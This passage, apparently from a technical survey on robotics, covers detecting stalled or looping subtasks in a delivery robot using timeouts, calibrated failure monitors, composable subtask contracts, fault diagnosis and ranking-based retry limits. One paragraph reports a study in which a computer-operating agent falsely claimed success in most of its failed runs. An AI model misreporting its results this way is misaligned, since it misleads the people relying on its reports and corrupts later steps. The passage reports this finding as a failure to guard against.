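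This break-even probability doesn't depend on how often attempts get stuck, so a monitor that outputs a well-calibrated probability could use the same threshold in every building. The best timeout, however, would range from about 30 seconds if 20% of attempts get stuck to about 61 seconds if 1% do.

### Cheap fallbacks and staged alarms

Now suppose the alarm only makes the gripper release and regrip the handle, and that the loss from interrupting a healthy attempt is 5 units instead of 60. Waiting another second is then worth only 0.5 units if the attempt is healthy. The break-even probability falls to one third, which the attempt reaches after 22 seconds. If regripping always ends the stall, the expected loss is 1.6 units, compared with 2.3 for the same fallback at 45 seconds. About 10% of healthy attempts trigger the earlier alarm, which is acceptable because each false alarm loses only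 5 units.

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) pairs a learned failure detector with a lightweight recovery method. On 2,772 test runs, 135 of them failures, the detector flagged 80% of failures and 2.0% of successes at a threshold of 0.99. At 0.9, it flagged 96% of failures and 6.1% of successes. The lower threshold catches about 22 more failures and adds about 108 false alarms, or about five for each extra failure caught. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile if interrupting a healthy run does less than a fifth of the harm that catching a failure prevents.

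A fallback with a small penalty won't end every stall, so a robot may also need one with a larger penalty, and it can use a separate time threshold for each. Suppose the robot tries a new grip after 22 seconds and calls a person after 45, and that each call carries a penalty of 60 units whether or not the attempt is stuck. Suppose also that the new grip immediately opens the door in half of stuck attempts and doesn't change a healthy attempt's chances. The expected penalty per attempt, counting every new grip and every call, is then 4.4 units, compared with 5.7 for calling a person at 45 seconds without trying a new grip. Trying the new grip first lowers the expected penalty if it rescues more than about 17% of stuck attempts.

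A CUSUM monitor can also use two thresholds. For the progress increments above, a threshold that allows one false alarm per 100 steps detects a stall after about 15 steps, and one that allows one per 10,000 detects it after about 49. The robot can slow down or try a new grip at the lower threshold and stop at the higher one.

However, the first response changes the data that the second threshold is applied to. An attempt interrupted by a new grip lasts longer and produces different scores from an uninterrupted one. The engineer therefore has to calibrate the second threshold on successful runs recorded with the first response switched on.

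## Progress across a chain of subtasks

A delivery succeeds only if every subtask in it succeeds, so each policy and each monitor must meet stricter requirements than it would alone. Chaining subtasks also makes a new kind of stall possible, in which every subtask finishes but the delivery never does.

### Contracts that fit together

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, worked out when subtask contracts can be joined. Let $I_c$ be the entry states of policy $c$ and $F_c$ its exit states. For every two policies $i$ and $j$, they require

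$$F_i \subseteq I_j \quad\text{or}\quad F_i \cap I_j = \varnothing.$$

The door policy must be able to start from either all of the states in which the driving policy may stop or none of them. The planner then needs to know only that the drive succeeded, not exactly where the robot stopped.

The planner uses a small model in which policy $c$ leads to the next subtask with probability $p_c$ and to a failure state otherwise. A policy that runs out of time ends the whole run. Neary and colleagues prove that if every policy meets its contract, the real task succeeds at least as often as the model predicts. Three subtasks at 95% each guarantee $0.95^3$, or 86%, overall. Guaranteeing 95% for the delivery requires 98.3% from each subtask. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't assume independence, because each $p_c$ must hold from every entry state, including the worst one the previous policy may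 leave.

The planner can also revise the contracts. In a simulated labyrinth, the shortest route led through rooms with lava, and one policy on that route had to succeed 97% of the time but reached only 88% before its training budget ran out. The planner then chose a longer route around the lava and set new requirements for the policies on it, and the success rate of the whole task rose above the required 95%.

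Each of these success rates was estimated from 300 trial runs. If 291 of 300 runs succeed, an exact binomial calculation puts the true rate above about 95%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to the average over randomly chosen entry states, but the theorem needs a bound for the worst entry state. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) provides such a bound for systems with a known model by training a reach-avoid certificate with each policy and combining the certified probabilities.

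Later work applied the contracts to physical robots. *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) used them to drive a Warthog, an unmanned ground vehicle, and adjusted the entry and exit conditions where simulation and reality differed. In *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026), a person writes a contract for practising a subtask on a real robot arm, stating where an attempt starts, what learning may change, what counts as success and how to reset the scene. After practice, the arm unplugged and replugged a cable in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 10 of 20.

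Klukas and Neary give each subtask in a team's task a small automaton with three states: *armed* if the subtask may still be needed, *active* if it can be carried out now, and *resolved* if it can no longer be needed. A monitor could use these states to decide when to start and stop a subtask's clock. Their method reassigns subtasks among robots and adjusts the required success probabilities during training, but it doesn't change any of the engineer's timeouts. They tested it only in grid worlds and point out that their success estimates are not certified lower bounds.

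### False alarms over three subtasks

Suppose each of the three subtasks has a monitor that aborts 5.2% of healthy attempts, as the 28-second timeout does for the door policy. If the errors are independent, the share of healthy deliveries that the monitors abort is

$$1 - (1-0.052)^3 = 14.8\%,$$

compared with 3.0% if each monitor aborts 1%. With ten subtasks, the 5.2% monitors would abort 41% of healthy runs.

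The errors may well be dependent; poor lighting, for example, may trigger all three monitors in the same run. The total then lies between 5.2%, if the false alarms always fall on the same runs, and 15.6%, if they never overlap.

In *FRAMES*, Periasami, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for a simulated humanoid robot. Each skill has a contract with a precondition, a success condition and failure conditions, and a vision-language model checks the skill against it about once a second. The monitor caught 48 of 50 failures and wrongly rejected 4 of 50 successes. At that 8% false rejection rate per skill, it would reject 22% of healthy runs in a chain of three skills. Because the test included only 50 successes, the true figure for the chain could be anywhere from about 7% to 47%. The researchers have not yet evaluated the monitor together with the recovery that its alarms would trigger.

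To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, the engineer can allow each of the three monitors a rate of about 1.7%. For attempts like those at the door, the timeout then rises from 29 seconds to 39, or to 51 for a chain of ten. The extra delay is moderate because each additional second removes a tenth of the remaining false alarms.

Conformal calibration then needs at least 59 successful runs per subtask instead of 19, because each subtask's guarantee must be one third of 5%. An alternative that needs less data is to put the three scores on a common scale and calibrate one threshold on the highest score in each complete delivery. Nineteen successful deliveries are then enough for a 5% guarantee, which holds however the errors depend on each other.

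### Lending time to a slow subtask

If each subtask has its own 28-second deadline, a robot that drives to the door in 5 seconds can't use the remaining 23 to open it. A budget of 84 seconds shared by all three subtasks allows this. The table compares several rules, assuming that all three subtasks behave like the door policy and that a healthy attempt finishes with probability 0.1 in each second.

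| Rule | Healthy deliveries aborted | Delay if the first subtask is stuck | Average delay if the third is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 s for each subtask | 14.9% | 28 s | 28 s |
| Finish the subtasks by 28, 56 and 84 s | 6.3% | 28 s | 66 s |
| 84 s in total | 0.8% | 84 s | 64 s |
| 84 s in total, at most 50 s each | 1.8% | 50 s | 49 s |

The shared budget aborts far fewer healthy deliveries because three slow subtasks in a row are rare. However, a subtask stuck at the start uses up the whole budget before the alarm goes off. Adding a generous limit on each subtask, as in the last row, removes much of that delay and raises the false abort rate by only one percentage point.

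The second row resembles the schedule in the *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026), which describes software for running language-model agents. That schedule sets the end of each phase as a fraction of the total time, counted from the start of the task, so a phase that begins early has more time. When a phase overruns, the agent gets another 5% of the total time before the software tells it to move on.

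A planner can go further and decide at each point how to use what is left. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Time, Within Budget*, describe the state of a run by the set $S$ of finished subtasks, the money $b$ left and the time $h$ left. The highest achievable probability of finishing everything within both limits satisfies

$$V(S,b,h) = \max_a \sum_U \Pr(U \mid S,a)\; V\bigl(S \cup U,\ b - C(a),\ h - \Delta(a)\bigr),$$

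where the action $a$ assigns a model and a number of parallel attempts to each available subtask, $C(a)$ and $\Delta(a)$ are the money and time this takes, and $U$ is the set of subtasks that it completes. The value is 1 when every subtask is finished and 0 when no affordable action remains.

Solving this exactly takes too long for large tasks, so Wang and colleagues estimate the values by simulation and plan again after each result. On coding and formal proof tasks, their planner finished within the limits more often than either an even split of the money or a fixed number of retries. The experiments don't isolate the benefit of sharing time, because the even split divided only the money. The method also depends on knowing each subtask's success rate, and errors in the estimated rates lowered the completion rate by up to 6 percentage points.

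For the delivery robot, the same idea means monitoring the probability that the whole delivery will be on time, instead of checking whether the current subtask has taken too long. A healthy robot that is still on its first subtask at second 40 has an 83% chance of finishing all three by second 84, although a 28-second subtask deadline would already have stopped it. *Time-Indexed Skill Success Models for Latency-Aware Skill Selection and Timing* (2026) uses a learned model to predict whether a skill will succeed, where success requires the follow-up skills to finish in time too. The model takes the time left until the deadline as an input.

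The budget also has to leave time for the fallback. *RoboMATCH* (2026) includes a failed tower-building run in which an alert about a slipping object was still unresolved near the step limit.

### What caused the alarm

An alarm from the door monitor can have at least five causes, and retrying is the right response to only some of them. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) makes the general point that different failures can produce the same alarm but need entirely different responses.

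| Cause | Example | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad start | The robot stopped 1.5 metres from the door | Run the driving policy again, then the door policy |
| Broken assumption | Somebody has locked the door | Ask for it to be unlocked, or take another route |
| Policy failure | The gripper keeps slipping off a working handle | Retry from a different pose, or use another policy |
| Impossible goal | The handle has broken off and there is no other way in | Stop and report to a person |
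| Monitor error | The door is opening slowly | Let the policy continue and record the false alarm |

Contracts help to separate these causes. Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, evaluate each component's contract on the log of a failed run. A component is to blame only if its assumptions held but its guarantees did not, in which case the result is *fail*. The result is *idle* if the assumptions did not hold, and *active* if both the assumptions and the guarantees held.

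If the robot starts 1.5 metres from the door, the door policy's contract is idle, and the search moves to the driving policy, which was supposed to bring the robot within arm's length. If the driving policy's assumptions held, its contract fails, and running the door policy again would not help. Graebener and colleagues also compute which conditions could have contributed to a given system failure, so that an engineer doesn't have to check every condition in the log.

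The method needs a violated guarantee, and a stall alarm usually comes before there is one. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the same three results to language-model agents while they run, and there "active" can also mean that an obligation is still pending. Until the deadline passes, the robot therefore needs more direct evidence:

| Possible causes | Observation that separates them |
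|---|---|
| Bad start or broken assumption | The robot's position when the subtask began, and the state of the lock |
| Bad start or policy failure | Whether that first position was within the entry conditions |
| Bad start or impossible goal | Whether the door could be opened from a correct position |
| Bad start or monitor error | Whether the robot is reaching the handle despite the alarm |
| Broken assumption or policy failure | Whether the handle turns fully while the door stays shut |
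| Broken assumption or impossible goal | Whether somebody can restore the assumption, for example with a key |
| Broken assumption or monitor error | Whether the latch has come free |
| Policy failure or impossible goal | Whether another policy, or a person steering the arm, could still open the door |
| Policy failure or monitor error | Whether a separate hinge sensor shows the door opening further |
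| Impossible goal or monitor error | Whether the handle is still there and the door still moves |

The robot can sensibly check the hinge first, because the reading takes no time and can keep the robot from stopping an attempt that is working. It can then look up its starting position in the log, test the lock and inspect the handle. If all these checks come out normal, the remaining explanation is policy failure, so that diagnosis is only as reliable as the checks. Causes can also occur together, as when the robot stops too far from a locked door.

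The monitor's evidence may be ambiguous. In three of the trials by Periasami and colleagues, the robot approached a box safely, but the monitor reported a collision because the hands looked close to the box in the images. It did so even though it also received contact data. For unclear cases, *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026) has the robot look again or return control to the planner. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026) first diagnoses the failure and then picks the smallest sufficient repair. The repairs range from repeating a movement, to computing a new path for it, to making a new plan.

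When a subtask starts badly, often an earlier success report was wrong. In *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), an agent operating a desktop computer claimed success at the end of 64 of its 71 failed runs. If such an agent handled one step of a longer task, the next step would begin on the false assumption that the previous one had succeeded. The robot should check the exit condition with a sensor or a separate program before it starts the next policy.

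A condition can also fail after it has been checked. *RESETTLE* (2026) describes runs in which a robot lost an object and the alarm came only after the arm had moved on, so the robot never recovered it. To avoid this, the carrying policy's monitor needs to check throughout the subtask that the parcel is still in the gripper.

### A loop made of successful subtasks

Suppose the robot has only one arm and has put the parcel down to free its gripper. It now has to open the door, pick up the parcel and carry it through. The self-closing door shuts just as the robot lifts the parcel. The planner detects that the door is closed and runs the door policy again, so the robot puts the parcel back on the floor.

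| Second | Situation | Subtask just completed | Subtasks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | door shut, parcel on the floor | – | 3 |
| 10 | door open, parcel on the floor | open the door, 10 s | 2 |
| 18 | door shut, parcel in the gripper | pick up the parcel, 8 s | 3 |
| 28 | door open, parcel on the floor | open the door, 10 s | 2 |
| 36 | door shut, parcel in the gripper | pick up the parcel, 8 s | 3 |

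Both policies always meet their contracts well within 28 seconds, so neither monitor ever raises an alarm. A limit on consecutive failures of a subtask doesn't help either, because no subtask fails.

*Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning* (Kartašev, Salér and Ögren, 2021) describes the same problem in a computer game. A *behaviour tree* is a controller that repeatedly checks a hierarchy of conditions and runs the action needed for the first one that doesn't hold. One learned policy chases a cow, and another moves the player away from fire. If a fire burns between the player and the cow, the first policy moves the player towards the cow, the second moves the player back from the fire, and the two alternate indefinitely.

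Their remedy is to identify the conditions that each action must preserve and to penalise the policy for breaking them during training. Only some of the subgoals reached so far need to be preserved. For example, the player needs materials to make a sword, but no longer needs them once the sword exists. The pick-up policy must keep the door open throughout the pick-up. This is a safety property, so an ordinary monitor can report the moment when it fails. The method works only for interactions that the engineer has foreseen.

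### Ranking the whole task

The last column of the table gives the *distance to acceptance*, the number of subtasks left before the delivery is complete. It shows the loop without a specific rule about doors.

Ding, Lazar and Belta (2012), in *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems*, define such a distance for any formula in linear temporal logic. They combine a finite map of the system with the formula's Büchi automaton and compute the shortest path from each combined state to an accepting state that the system can keep returning to. If there is no such path, the distance is infinite, which means the goal is impossible, provided that the map is correct. The map is essential because the automaton for "eventually deliver the parcel" has only the states "waiting" and "done", and the distance on the automaton alone would be 1 throughout the loop.

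The number of subtasks left doesn't change while the robot works on one of them, so it can't reveal a robot that is stuck at the handle. A *lexicographic ranking* combines it with a measure of progress inside the current subtask. Let $d$ be the number of subtasks left and $v$ a ranking function for the current one, such as the length of the remaining route or simply the seconds left on its clock. The pair must fall at every step in the following sense:

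$$(d',v') \prec (d,v) \quad\text{if}\quad d' < d, \quad\text{or}\quad d' = d \ \text{ and }\ v' \le v - 1.$$

The pairs are compared by $d$ first, and by $v$ only if the $d$ values are equal. When the robot completes a subtask, $d$ falls and $v$ may start again at a high value. If $v$ never starts above 28, three subtasks take at most about 84 steps. A robot stuck at the handle violates the condition because $v$ stops falling or reaches zero before the subtask is complete. The looping robot violates it at second 18, when $d$ rises from 2 to 3. A shared budget would also stop the loop, but only at second 84.

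If the door shuts only some of the time, the ranking has to fall on average. *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (2017) introduced this version to prove that programs with random choices terminate. In every state outside the goal, some component must fall by a fixed amount on average while the components before it do not rise on average. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) restates the result that if such a ranking exists, the system reaches the goal with probability 1.

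Counting subtasks may not give a valid ranking of this kind. Suppose the door shuts during 60% of pick-ups. A pick-up then raises $d$ from 2 to an average of $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.2$. The robot still gets through eventually, because each round has a 40% chance of success. Replacing the values 3, 2 and 1 with 6, 5 and 1 solves the problem, because the average after a pick-up is then $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 6 = 4$, down from 5. To choose these values, the engineer needs to know how often the door shuts.

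### Why retries need a limit

An alarm at the first rise of $d$ would often be premature. Suppose that 5% of doors always shut before the robot has lifted the parcel and that the others stay open long enough in 70% of rounds. After one failed round, the probability that the robot is at a door that always shuts too early is 15%. After three failed rounds, it is 66%.

The monitor should therefore permit some retries, but unlimited retries would let the loop run forever. The monitor can prevent this by putting the number of retries left, $r$, at the front of the ranking. Each time $d$ rises, $r$ must fall by one, so the triple $(r,d,v)$ still falls at every step. With $R$ retries, the delivery ends or triggers an alarm within about $84(R+1)$ seconds. For $R=2$ the limit is 252 seconds, but the loop at the door triggers the alarm at second 54, when $d$ rises for the third time. At the doors that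 usually stay open, 2.7% of deliveries are stopped because three rounds fail in a row.

The retry count has to cover the whole delivery. If it reset after every successful subtask, the robot would regain all its retries each time it opened the door. For a recurring obligation, the count can reset after each parcel is delivered.

Convergence results for behaviour trees depend on the same restriction. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) shows that a robot that moves through $N$ subtasks strictly in order, spending at most $\tau$ seconds on each, finishes within $N\tau$ seconds. If each switch between subtasks moves the robot forward only with probability $p$, the bound on the average time becomes $N\tau/p^N$. For three subtasks of 28 seconds, this is 115 seconds at $p = 0.9$ and 672 seconds at $p = 0.5$. If the door always shuts, $p = 0$ and there is no bound. *An Extended Convergence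 Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) permits cycles between subtasks but has to assume that none of them goes on forever. A retry limit enforces that assumption during the run, but it sometimes ends a delivery that would have succeeded.

Counting repetitions is a rougher alternative for agents without a reliable task automaton. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts how often an agent has taken the same action in the same observed state, because repeating an action can be useful once the state has changed. If the agent proposes an action it has already taken twice in that state, a language model chooses up to two actions instead. The state description leaves out the step number and the history because they change even in a loop. In the loop at the door, this rule would apply at second 46, when the robot is about to pick up the parcel for the third time with the door open, if the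 state description includes both the door and the parcel.

Once the retries run out, the fallback has to change the sequence, because running the door policy again would only restart the loop. The robot could wedge the door open before it picks up the parcel, or ask a person to hold the door.
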